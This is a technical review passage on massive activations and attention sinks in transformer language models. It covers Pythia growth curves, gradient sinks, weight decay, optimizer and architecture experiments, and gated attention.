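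The ratio can rise while the rms falls. Suppose a token has 512 channels, the largest at 40 and the rest at 0.2. The ratio of the largest to the others is 200, and the rms is about 1.8. If the largest falls to 30 later in training and the rest fall to 0.1, the ratio rises to 300 while the rms falls to about 1.3.

In layer 5 of the 51-million-parameter model that McClendon and colleagues trained, the ratio of the largest activation to the median rose throughout training. The largest activation itself peaked near step 20,000 of 40,000 and then declined, but the median fell faster. A reader who saw only the ratio would think the massive activation was still growing.

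### A growth law for the Pythia models

Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, tracked the ratio in all nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They used ten text sequences and at least 37 checkpoints per model, and took the median over all tokens. By the end of training, the highest ratio was 83 in the smallest model, 2,350 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3,200 in the largest.

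They fitted one curve to every layer, with different values for its five parameters:

$$r(t) = A\,e^{-\kappa x}\log x + K, \qquad x = \tau t + t_0$$

Here $t$ is the training step. $A$ sets the height of the curve, $\kappa$ the rate at which growth gives way to decay, and $K$ the level the curve eventually approaches. $\tau$ stretches time and $t_0$ shifts it. (The paper writes $\lambda$ for $\kappa$ and $\gamma$ for $\tau$, but $\lambda$ usually stands for weight decay.) The fit is close, with an average $R^2$ of 0.984 over 188 layers, where 1 is a perfect fit.

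The curves have two shapes. In the one-billion-parameter model, the ratio in layers 4 to 15 rises quickly, then more and more slowly, and is still rising when training ends. In layers 1 to 3 and in layer 16, the last, it peaks early and then falls. The shapes probably differ because the middle layers carry the massive activation, while the first three come before the model has fully written it and the last comes after the model has cancelled most of it. A falling ratio in the last layer could therefore mean that the model has become better at cancelling the activation.

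Setting the slope of the curve to zero gives $x\log x = 1/\kappa$, and so the step at which the ratio peaks:

$$t_{\text{peak}} = \frac{e^{W(1/\kappa)} - t_0}{\tau}$$

$W$ is the Lambert function, defined by $W(z)\,e^{W(z)} = z$. The formula gives every layer a peak, and the middle layers' peaks come after the end of training. But the fitting procedure only allowed positive values of $\kappa$, which guarantees a peak somewhere. The data don't show whether the middle layers would ever peak.

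Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues also tried to predict the five parameters from a model's design, using features such as depth, width and number of attention heads. On held-out layers, the best $R^2$ was 0.85 for $K$ and 0.66 for $\kappa$, but only 0.06 for $\tau$, which strongly influences when the peak comes. Even the good results may not carry over to new models, because the 188 data points come from only nine models and a random split would place layers of the same model in both the training and the test set. Design features also vary together in the Pythia family, so their effects are hard to separate.

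The law describes the ratio but doesn't explain it. It fits the 51-million-parameter model almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.999$) even in the layer where the largest activation fell for half of training. Any explanation therefore has to account for the numerator and the denominator separately.

### Gradients collect at the first token

It is puzzling that the numerator grows so large, because after RMSNorm a larger spike barely changes the next block's input. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) look for the reason in the backward pass.

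After a model has made its predictions, training works backwards through the layers and computes a gradient for every vector, which measures how the loss would change if that vector changed slightly. The gradients of the weights follow from these. Attention plays a part in both directions. Token $k$'s output in a head is $o_k = \sum_j a_{k,j} v_j$, so the gradient at token $s$'s value is

$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k \ge s} a_{k,s}\,\nabla_{o_k}\mathcal{L}.$$

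The attention weight $a_{k,s}$ scales both the value passed forward from $s$ to $k$ and the gradient passed back from $k$ to $s$. If 1,000 later tokens each give the first token 80% of their attention, it receives their gradients with a total weight of 800, while an ordinary token might receive gradients with a total weight of about 1. Chen and colleagues call a token where gradients accumulate this way a gradient sink.

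The size of the sum depends on whether the gradients point in a common direction. The theorem assumes that they share an average $\mu$. The expected squared length of the sum is then at least $M_s^2\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, where $M_s$ is the total attention that token $s$ receives. If the gradients had no common direction, they would partly cancel, and this lower bound would be zero.

Chen and colleagues measured gradients at the input to attention in their own models and in four public ones, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times larger than the mean over the next 31 tokens. Most of the excess came through the values and some through the keys. The gradient through the first token's query is exactly zero because that token can attend only to itself.

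### How a large hidden state shields a token

RMSNorm divides a vector by its rms, so if the vector is 100 times larger, a change of a given size moves the output only a hundredth as far. Gradients shrink by the same factor on the way back. With $y = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$ and gains $g_i$, Chen and colleagues prove that

$$\lVert\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\rVert \;\le\; \frac{\max_i |g_i|}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}\;\lVert\nabla_y \mathcal{L}\rVert.$$

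The left side is the gradient that passes back through this RMSNorm into the hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, the rms is about 48 for the token with the larger pair of massive activations and about 0.2 for an ordinary token. For the same gains, the bound is therefore about 240 times lower for the token with massive activations, which is more than enough to offset a gradient 10 to 100 times too large.

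Chen and colleagues found this pattern in their models. At the first token, the gradient grew sharply as it passed back through the attention block, and RMSNorm then reduced it most where the hidden state was largest. After this reduction, the gradient in the residual stream had nearly the same magnitude below most attention blocks as above them. The researchers conclude that massive activations regulate gradients and keep training stable.

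The bound shows that a large hidden state would shield a token, but not what makes the hidden state large. The training loss has no term for the size of gradients. RMSNorm's output also doesn't depend on the length of its input $x$, so the gradient that comes back through it is perpendicular to $x$ and, to first order, doesn't change its length. As McClendon and colleagues point out, the bound also sets only a minimum size for a massive activation. It therefore can't explain why one would stop growing or start shrinking.

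### The V-scale test

If massive activations are a response to concentrated gradients, weakening those gradients should make them smaller. Chen and colleagues tested this with V-scale, which shortens each value vector before attention combines them:

$$\hat v = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2 + C}\,v$$

Each head learns its own constant $C$. Sink tokens tend to have short value vectors, so V-scale affects them most. When $\lVert v\rVert^2$ is a ninth of $C$, only 10 to 28% of the gradient passes through, depending on its direction, compared with 90 to 108% when $\lVert v\rVert^2$ is nine times $C$. V-scale leaves queries and keys unchanged, so it doesn't directly change the attention weights.

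In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, V-scale cut the median ratio of the first token's gradient to that of its neighbours from 40.3 to 5.6. Attention sinks remained strong, but the first token's hidden state had a clearly smaller norm. The largest reduction was in the output of the feed-forward blocks, which V-scale doesn't alter directly. A model with one billion parameters gave the same result, and its perplexity on WikiText was almost the same with V-scale (22.83) as without it (22.84).

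V-scale also shrinks the values in the forward pass, which could have its own effects. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a control model with 0.3 billion parameters, in which they applied the V-scale formula only to the gradients and left the forward pass unchanged. Massive activations shrank about as much as with V-scale, and sinks largely survived. This is the best evidence for the gradient account, because the control and the standard model have the same forward pass and differ only in how their gradients are computed.

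The paper reports the length of the first token's vector, not its largest channel or the median, so it isn't clear whether the models' activations would still count as massive under the usual threshold. There is indirect evidence that the extreme values shrank. Rounding to 8 bits with one fixed range for all tokens works badly if a few values are huge, and it raised the perplexity of the ordinary one-billion-parameter model to 33.6 but that of the V-scale model only to 25.5.

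The control also allows another explanation. The weights that produce a massive activation learn from the gradient at the first token, and V-scale weakens that gradient. The activations may have stayed small because these weights had a weaker gradient to learn from, rather than because the model had less need for a shield. AdamW, the optimizer in these runs, rescales each weight's gradient by its usual size, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

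McClendon and colleagues tested whether the shielding depends on the massive activation in particular. In their 51-million-parameter model, they deleted the massive activation and six other large channels, one at a time, and measured the gradient each time. The product of gradient and rms was 0.94 without the massive activation and between 0.89 and 0.95 without each of the others, so the massive activation did not stand out. However, deleting it changed the rms by only about 5%, so a gradient that didn't depend on the rms at all would have given nearly the same product.

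A second experiment tests the role of the whole token more directly. The researchers doubled the massive activation in one copy of the model. In another, they enlarged the 16 largest channels together until the token had the same rms as in the first copy. After 300 further training steps, the first copy had lost 73% of the excess rms and the second 71%. Training therefore shrank the token about equally in both copies, although doubling the massive activation had distorted the token's direction 11 times as much.

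### Weight decay

What limits the growth, according to McClendon and colleagues, is weight decay. At each step, AdamW updates a weight vector $w$ as follows:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(\tilde g + \lambda w)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\tilde g$ is the gradient after AdamW has divided each entry by its usual size, and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction.

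They took a checkpoint of the 51-million-parameter model near the peak and continued training for 8,000 steps with and without weight decay, using the same data in the same order. The median activation kept rising without weight decay, but with it the median fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate followed its usual downward schedule. Weight decay therefore causes the decline in the general scale of activations, at least in this model. The evidence that it also causes the massive activation to decline is weaker, because at a constant learning rate the massive activation levelled off and didn't fall.

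They then repeated the continuation with four values of $\lambda$ between 0.05 and 0.4. With more weight decay, the massive activation peaked earlier and lower. The peak height was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so an eightfold increase in weight decay lowers it by a factor of about three. With no weight decay, the activation did not peak in the period they observed.

A simple balance can describe this. Suppose that an activation of size $m$ is proportional to the size of the weights that write it, and that the push from $\tilde g$ to enlarge them is $c\,m^q$. Growth stops when this push equals the pull of weight decay, which is proportional to $\lambda m$:

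$$c\,m^q \propto \lambda m \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m_{\text{peak}} \propto \lambda^{-1/(1-q)}$$

The observed exponent of $-\tfrac12$ requires $q=-1$, so the push weakens as the activation grows. McClendon and colleagues chose $q$ to match the data, so the theory doesn't predict the exponent. But a push proportional to $1/\lVert w\rVert$ also implies that the weights should grow with the square root of time before decay matters, and the researchers confirmed this separately.

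The balance does not hold during the decline. At $\lambda=0.1$, the activation fell even as the writing weights grew from 10.8 to 11.5, because the activation per unit of weight dropped from 4.2 to 3.2. McClendon and colleagues could not establish why it dropped. If the weights were still growing after the activation had peaked, the balance can't have held exactly at the peak either.

McClendon and colleagues ran all of these interventions on the smallest of their three models. They trained the models, from smallest to largest, on only 2.0, 0.7 and 0.2 billion tokens, compared with about 300 billion for each Pythia model. The figures above also imply an activation of only about 45 near its peak, well below the usual threshold of 100.

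### Optimizer settings at seven billion parameters

Shangwen Sun et al. checked this at a more realistic size, using seven-billion-parameter models. They varied which positions were included in the loss and also changed the optimizer settings one at a time. The standard run used 100 billion tokens, a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that fell to a tenth of its maximum. In AdamW, a higher $\beta_2$ gives older gradients more weight in the estimate of a gradient's usual size.

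| Run | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Learning rate × ¼ | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| Learning rate × 2 | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
| Learning rate × 4 | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |
| Learning rate not lowered over time | 10.7 | 56.8% | 2,870 |
| $\beta_2$ = 0.9 (standard 0.95) | 10.1 | 49.0% | 2,832 |
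| $\beta_2$ = 0.999 | 10.7 | 20.9% | 1,855 |
| 200 billion tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

Removing weight decay more than triples the largest activation and makes perplexity slightly worse. This agrees with the small model, in which activations kept growing without weight decay. The runs aren't enough to test the exponent of $-\tfrac12$, because they include only one nonzero value of $\lambda$.

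At the end of training, the largest activation in the run with 200 billion tokens was half as large as in the standard run. That would fit a rise followed by a decline, but the two runs had different learning-rate schedules, so comparing their final values can't establish how activations change within one run. The table also shows that large activations aren't a sign of a good model. The longest run and the run with $\beta_2=0.999$ have almost the same largest activation, but the longest run has the best perplexity in the table and the other has one of the worst.

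These results fit poorly with the gradient account. If attention sinks create the pressure that massive activations relieve, one might expect more sinks to go with larger spikes. But in the run with 200 billion tokens, the sink ratio rose while the spike halved. When Shangwen Sun et al. left the first 1,024 positions out of the training loss, sinks weakened and the spike grew tenfold, to 38,470.

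The second result may contradict the account less than it seems to, because Shangwen Sun et al. computed the sink ratio on sequences of 64 tokens, and this model had never trained to predict anything at those positions. It could have strong sinks further into a text. The sink ratio is also a count of heads, which gives little information about how large the gradients are or whether they agree. Measuring gradients at the first token in these runs, over the positions that the models trained on, would show whether the account holds.

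### Why particular channels win

Neither the gradient bound nor the weight-decay balance favors a particular channel, and the choice looks random. The three Pythia-410m runs have no top channels in common, as one would expect if each run picked its three at random from 1,024. In the 51-million-parameter model, the leading channel is 207 with one seed and 263 with another. The number of large channels, the layer where they first appear and the position of the spike token can also differ between seeds.

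The channels that carry the massive activations are settled early in training. In Pythia-410m, the three channels that end with the largest activations hold the top three ranks from about step 4,000 of 143,000. In the smaller model, the top channel is first 221, then 308, and then 207, which stays on top from about step 5,000.

The winning channels' share of the spike token's squared length then keeps growing for most of training. In Pythia-410m, it rose from 55% to 99% between steps 16,000 and 143,000, mainly because other large channels shrank one after another. The max-to-median ratio doesn't show this change because it had largely settled by step 10,000. The winning channels gained about 2.9 times as much as the others lost, so their growth wasn't simply a transfer from those channels.

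At step 16,000, deleting any one of the three channels reduced average attention to the first token by at most 0.015, while deleting all three reduced it by 0.08, so the channels are partly redundant. In the finished model, however, this attention increased slightly when Li clamped the same three channels. The channels' role may change during training, or the results may differ because McClendon and colleagues used a single sequence and Li used eight.

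AdamW helps to explain how large channels stay large. In Pythia-410m, the raw gradients that maintain these channels are about a hundred times too weak to offset weight decay. AdamW divides each gradient by its usual size, which amplifies gradients that are small but steady. After this rescaling, the push that maintains the large channels is stronger than the decay, while the same push stays near zero for randomly chosen channels. But channels that later collapsed received about as strong a push as those that stayed large, so the rescaling doesn't explain which channels stay large.

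McClendon and colleagues also tested whether a model stops adding large channels once the first token attracts enough attention. If so, the number of channels that stay large should depend on that attention. Across repeated runs of two smaller Pythia models, the correlation between the two was about zero.

The comparison between channels that develop massive activations and those that don't begins at step 16,000, long after the ranking of the top channels has settled, so the cause may no longer be visible. An experiment could train several models from identical weights for the first 4,000 steps, changing only the order of the training data. If the same channels developed massive activations in every run, the initial weights would determine which ones do, but if the channels varied, the early data would matter too.

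## Training models without massive activations

Researchers test whether a model needs massive activations by changing its design, training it from scratch and measuring any that remain. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) sorts the changes that reduce attention sinks into two groups. Learned biases and gates give the model an explicit replacement for the sink, while modified softmax functions and changes to pre-training interrupt the process that produces it. The distinction is also useful for studying massive activations, because a replacement that makes them disappear suggests what they were for.

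### Explicit key and value biases

Mingjie Sun et al. argue that massive activations supply attention with a constant. If so, a model with parameters for that constant shouldn't develop them. To test this, they gave each head a learned key $k'$ and a learned value $v'$ that belong to no token. Without the causal mask, the formula is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V;k',v') = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top\;\; k']}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^\top\end{bmatrix}.$$

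Each query gets one additional score, and the softmax divides the attention between the tokens and this extra position. If the extra position receives the weight $p'$, the head adds $p'v'$ to its output. GPT-2 small has 144 heads with keys of length 64, so the change adds about 18,000 parameters to the model's 124 million.

"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" compares three small GPT-2 models: a standard one, one with a learned sink token in front of every text, as Xiao and colleagues had proposed, and one with an extra learned key $k'$ and value $v'$ in each attention head. All three performed equally well at the end of training, but only the model with $k'$ and $v'$ had no massive activations. Its largest activations rose gradually with depth instead of jumping.

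The model with the sink token starts every text with the same token, so that token's hidden state is a constant available from the start. The model still developed massive activations, so providing a constant is not enough to prevent them. One difference between the sink token and $k'$ and $v'$ is that each head can learn its own $k'$ and $v'$ independently, whereas all heads in a layer must compute the sink token's keys and values from the same hidden state. Another is that attention to $k'$ sends gradients to parameters rather than into a token's hidden state. The experiment therefore fits the bias theory and the theory of Chen and colleagues equally well; in the latter, massive activations shield a token from concentrated gradients.

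Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-2 on 50 billion tokens. The biases again reduced the largest activations, and much of the attention moved to the extra position. But the model with biases scored lower throughout training on HellaSwag, a test of picking the most sensible ending for a short passage. Models this small usually score only a little above chance on it, so the result is weak evidence that the biases do harm. It does show that two models with equal loss can differ on other measures.

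### Weight rescaling and Dynamic Tanh at one billion parameters

The biases did not work in a larger and more modern model. Owen and colleagues trained six versions of a one-billion-parameter LLaMA-style model on 100 billion tokens each. Besides the biases, they tested two other methods:

- **Target Variance Rescaling (TVR)** rescales the weight matrices during training to keep their standard deviation near a target, here 0.01.
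- **Dynamic Tanh (DyT)** replaces every RMSNorm with a function that acts on each channel separately, $\mathrm{DyT}(x)_i = g_i \tanh(\alpha x_i) + b_i$, where $\alpha$, $g_i$ and $b_i$ are learned.

The table gives their results. The ratio is calculated from the two columns before it, and accuracy is the mean over seven question sets. They do not report perplexity or a sink ratio for these models.

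| Version | Largest activation | Median | Ratio | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,416 | 0.8 | 1,770 | 50.3% |
| Key and value biases | 1,512 | 3.1 | 488 | 49.6% |
| TVR | 235 | 0.2 | 1,175 | 52.5% |
| DyT | 47 | 1.8 | 26 | 49.9% |
| Biases and TVR | 158 | 0.7 | 226 | 52.0% |
| DyT and TVR | 45 | 1.3 | 35 | 50.3% |

With the biases alone, the largest activation did not shrink. Attention went to the extra position from layer 3 to layer 6 and then returned to the BOS token. This fits the idea that massive activations accompany attention to a real token, but it doesn't explain why attention returned to the BOS token in the LLaMA-style model and not in GPT-2. The presence of a BOS token can't explain the difference, because Owen and colleagues put one in front of every document for both models.

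TVR limits all weights alike, so, as expected, it shrinks the largest activation and the median by similar factors, and their ratio stays above 1,000. Adding the biases lowers the maximum further and raises the median, bringing the ratio well below 1,000. The combination is more accurate than the standard model, but TVR alone is even more accurate, so the gain probably comes from TVR.

DyT removes massive activations on its own, but it lowers accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the DyT models needed larger initial weights than the standard one. Other settings made their accuracy much worse. Owen and colleagues also raised the TVR target to 0.02 when they combined DyT with TVR. In every version, some tokens still received a large share of the attention, although less so with DyT.

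### Changing the normalisation at seven billion parameters

Shangwen Sun et al. carried out the broadest set of tests, on the seven-billion-parameter models that they also used to study optimizer settings. Their sink ratio is the share of heads in which some position in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30% of the attention on average. These are the results for normalisation:

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
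|---|---|---|---|
| Before each block (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each block ("sandwich") | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| After each block, and before it only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

All three changes shrink the largest activation by a factor of seven or more without worsening perplexity. The sinks remain, so a model can form them with far smaller activations than usual. Shangwen Sun et al. found that the DyT model still uses the first token as its reference point, through some mechanism other than a huge activation.

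Two properties of DyT help explain why large values aren't useful with it. Unlike RMSNorm, DyT doesn't divide all channels by a common factor, so one huge channel can't suppress the rest. Tanh also levels off quickly. With $\alpha=1$, an input of 3 gives 0.995, and increasing the input to 3,000 adds only about 0.005 to the output.

In the variant in the table's third row, only queries and keys are computed from a normalised input. Shangwen Sun et al. conclude from its low peak that models produce massive activations mainly to influence queries and keys. Another possible explanation is that if the values and the feed-forward block receive the hidden state at full size, a spike of several thousand would pass straight into their outputs, so training would tend to avoid it. The variant comes from the OLMo family of open models, so its layout may also explain why OLMo-2-7B has no massive activations.

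The paper states a training budget of 100 billion tokens, but the settings in its appendix, 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, come to 10 billion. It gives one result per variant and no spread between runs, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 in perplexity mean little. It also doesn't report median activation magnitudes, so readers can't check whether a peak of 520 would still count as massive by the usual definition.

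### Why Gemma still has massive activations

Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 also normalise the output of each block, yet both have massive activations, and Gemma 3's are unusually large. This seems to contradict the result for sandwich normalisation. Shangwen Sun et al. explain that result by saying that the extra RMSNorm bounds what a block can add to the residual stream.

The bound is looser than it sounds because of the learned gains. With gain $g_i$ for channel $i$, RMSNorm can output at most $|g_i|\sqrt d$. The hidden state after $L$ blocks adds up these outputs:

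$$|h_{L,i}| \;\le\; |h_{0,i}| + \sqrt d\,\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} |g_{\ell,i}|$$

Shangwen Sun et al. leave the gains out of their formula because the next linear layer can absorb them. This reasoning holds for an RMSNorm before a block. But the output of an RMSNorm after a block goes directly into the hidden state, with no linear layer to absorb the gain, so a large gain allows a large value.

Even with all gains at 1, the bound would still allow massive activations. Their model has 4,096 channels and 64 blocks, so each block could write up to 64 into a channel and all of them together up to 4,096, slightly more than the standard model's peak. But no single block could write such a value. A peak of 520 would take at least nine blocks. This fits the Gemma models whose largest activations keep growing through much of the network.

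Gemma 3's activation sizes suggest that it has large gains as well. Its activations can exceed about 65,500, the largest number that the 16-bit format float16 can represent, so Owen and colleagues had to run these models in 32 bits. They cite an investigation that traced the overflow to the output normalisation in each block, which produced excessively large values. With gains of 1, that normalisation could not produce a value above $\sqrt d$, which is less than 80 in every Gemma 3 model, so the gains must be far above 1 in some channels.

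The learned gain can explain how Gemma gets around the bound, but not why training makes the gains so large. Gemma models also train on far more text than the seven-billion-parameter test models, so their gains may have had more time to grow. Training two sandwich models for equally long, one with learned gains and one with its output gains fixed at 1, would distinguish between these explanations.

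### Changing the feed-forward block and the heads

A gated feed-forward block can write a massive activation in one step because it multiplies two functions of its input. Shangwen Sun et al. replaced this block with simpler ones and also varied the number of heads and the length of their keys:

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (gated feed-forward, 32 heads of length 128) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
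| Feed-forward block without a gate (GeLU) | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| A single linear layer as feed-forward block | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention blocks instead of feed-forward blocks | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| 32 heads of length 8 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| 512 heads of length 8 | 10.7 | 11.0% | 1,205 |
| 16 heads of length 256 | 10.1 | 52.1% | 3,429 |

The block without a gate has two linear layers with a smooth nonlinear function, GeLU, between them. It produces almost the same peak as the gated version, so the quadratic mechanism can produce massive activations but isn't required for them. The linear layer and the attention-only model can't amplify a value as efficiently, so they build it up over many layers and reach less than a fifth of the usual size. Their perplexity is also worse.

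Shorter keys weaken the sinks sharply. Shangwen Sun et al.'s geometric explanation is that a head needs enough dimensions to keep the sink's key apart from all other keys. The peak also depends on the number of heads. With keys of length 8, it is about four times as large with 512 heads as with 32. The smallest peaks in the table come with some of the highest perplexities, so none of these changes is a practical way to avoid massive activations.

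### Gates on the attention output

A head that has nothing useful to add can send its attention to a sink, where the values are small. A gate does the same job directly. It multiplies the head's output for token $t$ by a number between 0 and 1, which it computes from that token's current normalised hidden state $\tilde h_t$:

$$\hat o_t = \sigma(w^\top \tilde h_t)\; o_t, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

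*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) introduced this design for language models and found that it can remove both attention sinks and massive activations. Shangwen Sun et al. tested which properties of the gate matter. A gate can have a separate value for each channel, each head, or only each token. It can depend on the hidden state or on fixed information such as the token's position or identity, or it can be a learned constant.

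| Gate depends on | One value per | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Hidden state | channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Hidden state | head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Hidden state | token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Nothing | channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Nothing | head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Nothing | token | 10.2 | 44.3% | 1,797 |
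| Position | – | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Token identity | – | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Only gates that depend on the hidden state bring the peak activation down to a few hundred. Removing most of the attention sinks as well requires a separate gate value for each head, which makes sense if only some heads should be active for a given token.

The constant gates are a useful control because they give the model no new ability. Multiplying a head's output by a fixed number is the same as rescaling part of the matrix that follows it. The peak still fell by about half with these gates, so a reduction of this size can come from small changes in how training proceeds, and isn't good evidence that a method replaces something the model needed.

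The result for working gates is also some evidence against the bias theory. A gate only multiplies, so it can't supply a constant. If the model needed the constant $v^*$ that sinks add to the attention output, a gate should not have made the sinks unnecessary. The result is easier to explain if sinks mainly serve to reduce a head's output when that output isn't useful. The GPT-2 experiment is compatible with this explanation too, because attention to $k'$ also takes weight away from the ordinary tokens.

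The gate's position also matters. When *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* gated only the values, before attention combines them, massive activations shrank but some attention sinks remained. According to figures quoted in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the largest activation fell from 1,053 to 125, while the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. V-scale, which also shrinks the values, has a similar effect, and both results fit the gradient account.

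Two later experiments also found smaller activations with a gate. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a largest activation of 17,536 on the first token without a gate and 378 with one. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports a drop from 74.9 to 36.2 in small pilot models. Even the value without the gate is too small to count as massive, and the drop of about half is no larger than the one the constant gates produced.

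### Changing the hidden state itself

Every block both reads from the hidden state and writes to it, and the model also makes its prediction from it. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tests whether massive activations are a side effect of this double role as scratchpad and answer. The architecture, called Ledger Residuals, gives each token two vectors. Blocks can write to and erase from the scratch vector $D$, but can only add to the protected vector $C$:

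$$u_\ell = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(D_{\ell-1} + \lambda_\ell \odot C_{\ell-1}), \qquad C_\ell = C_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\, P(D_\ell)$$

Here $u_\ell$ is the input to block $\ell$, $\lambda_\ell$ is a small learned weight, and $c_\ell$ is a gate that controls how much of the scratch vector, transformed by a learned map $P$, is added. By the end of training, the model predicts the next token from $C$ alone. If massive activations existed only because one vector has to do both jobs, $C$ should be free of them.

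Vemula trained models with 160 and 290 million parameters and measured two ratios. The channel ratio divides the average magnitude of the largest channel by that of the median channel, with averages taken over all tokens. The first-token ratio divides the largest channel's magnitude at the first token by its average. The product of the two ratios, in the last column, roughly shows how far that channel stands out at the first token.

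| 290-million-parameter model | Channel ratio | First-token ratio | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.3 | 1.01 | 29 |
| With normalised queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 | 0.9 |
| Two vectors: $C$ | 7.0 | 3.36 | 24 |
| Two vectors: $D$ | 17.8 | 2.63 | 47 |
| Two vectors, stronger penalty on adding to $C$: $C$ | 6.3 | 4.69 | 30 |

The protected vector's outlier is smaller than the standard model's but more concentrated on the first token. Making the penalty on adding to $C$ six times stronger concentrates the outlier further, and the same channel is then the largest in 96% of layers, up from 58%. All versions have about the same perplexity. Vemula concludes that the feature re-forms wherever the model takes its output from, which would suggest that the feature has a function.

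The experiment is a weak test of massive activations. In the standard model, the leading channel is about 28 times the median and no larger at the first token than elsewhere, so it resembles an outlier feature more than a massive activation. The models may also be undertrained, since the larger one has a higher perplexity (about 56) than the smaller one (about 41). Vemula trained each version only once and notes that the models are small.

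The design also makes $C$ likely to inherit whatever is in $D$. The map $P$ starts as the identity, so at first the model adds copies of the scratch vector to $C$. The leading channel is number 22 in both vectors, as expected from copying. The result is still evidence against the idea that a separate answer vector is enough to prevent the outlier. It is consistent with the account of Shangwen Sun et al., who attribute the outlier to the normalisation before each block, because Ledger Residuals keep that normalisation.

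Changing how the hidden state accumulates across layers had a larger effect in the pilot models of *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*. Block Attention Residuals replaces the plain running sum with a weighted selection from earlier layers. In a hybrid model, it cut the mean largest activation from 97.9 to 38.9, while attention to the sink rose slightly, from 18.3% to 20.2%. The starting activation was again below the usual threshold of 100.

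### Optimizers that don't favour channels

AdamW rescales the gradient of each weight separately, which gives individual channels a special status that they don't have in a linear layer. According to Shangwen Sun et al., Kaul and colleagues (2024) attribute the joint emergence of massive activations and attention sinks partly to such adaptive optimizers. Kaul and colleagues' alternative, OrthoAdam, rotates the gradients before rescaling them and then rotates the result back, so the rescaling is no longer aligned with the model's channels. Park and colleagues (2025) also chose an optimizer to avoid favouring particular channels.

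Such an optimizer could remove the concentration in a few channels and perhaps leave the rest of the mechanism intact. In LLaMA2-7B, the two massive activations at one token are 2,622 and −1,547, which give the vector a length of about 3,044. If a vector of the same length were spread evenly over all 4,096 channels, each would have a magnitude of only about 48, and a search for massive activations would find none. But RMSNorm would still divide the vector by the same factor, and the bound on the token's gradient would be the same. The length of the first token's vector is therefore worth reporting along with its largest activation.

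### Open models with gates or learned sinks

Some recent open models already contain one of these changes. The Qwen3.5 models gate the output of each full-attention layer, which follows three linear-attention layers of the Gated DeltaNet type. In the versions with 35, 122 and 397 billion parameters, Su and colleagues found the sink token's peak directly before the full-attention layer in 90 to 99% of cases, at about 1.6 to 2.3 times the highest value in the preceding linear-attention layers.

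These figures show the pattern across layers but not its absolute size, so it remains unclear whether the peaks in Qwen3.5 would pass the usual threshold. Su and colleagues also trained hybrid models with and without the gate. In a model with 340 million parameters, gating full attention made the peak much smaller, but a weak peak remained and became more visible as training went on. Removing the gates from the linear-attention layers made the peak moderately larger. In these models, gating therefore reduces the peak values but doesn't eliminate the process that produces them.

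Other models add a learned sink parameter to the softmax. Each head has a number $s$ that takes part in the competition for attention but has no value vector:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{e^{s} + \sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The weights on the tokens can now add up to less than one, so a head can reduce its output without attending to a useless token. DeepSeek-V4 has such a parameter. According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), the parameter doesn't absorb all the surplus attention, and the first token can still receive a substantial share. The LLaMA-style model with key and value biases behaved similarly and kept its massive activations.

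That comparison isn't enough to conclude that DeepSeek-V4 has massive activations, because attention sinks and massive activations can each occur without the other. With $s$ fixed at zero, the formula is known as softmax-1. Vemula notes that Kaul and colleagues found massive activations but no attention sinks in models trained with softmax-1. The hidden states of models with learned sinks therefore need a separate check, even if the attention maps show no attention sinks.

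### Are massive activations necessary?

Models with seven billion parameters don't appear to need massive activations for ordinary language modelling. Gates, Dynamic Tanh and a different placement of RMSNorm each cut the largest activation by a factor of nearly 20 or more without raising perplexity. This is consistent with LLaMA2's collapse when its massive activations are set to zero, because its later layers had already been trained to depend on those values.

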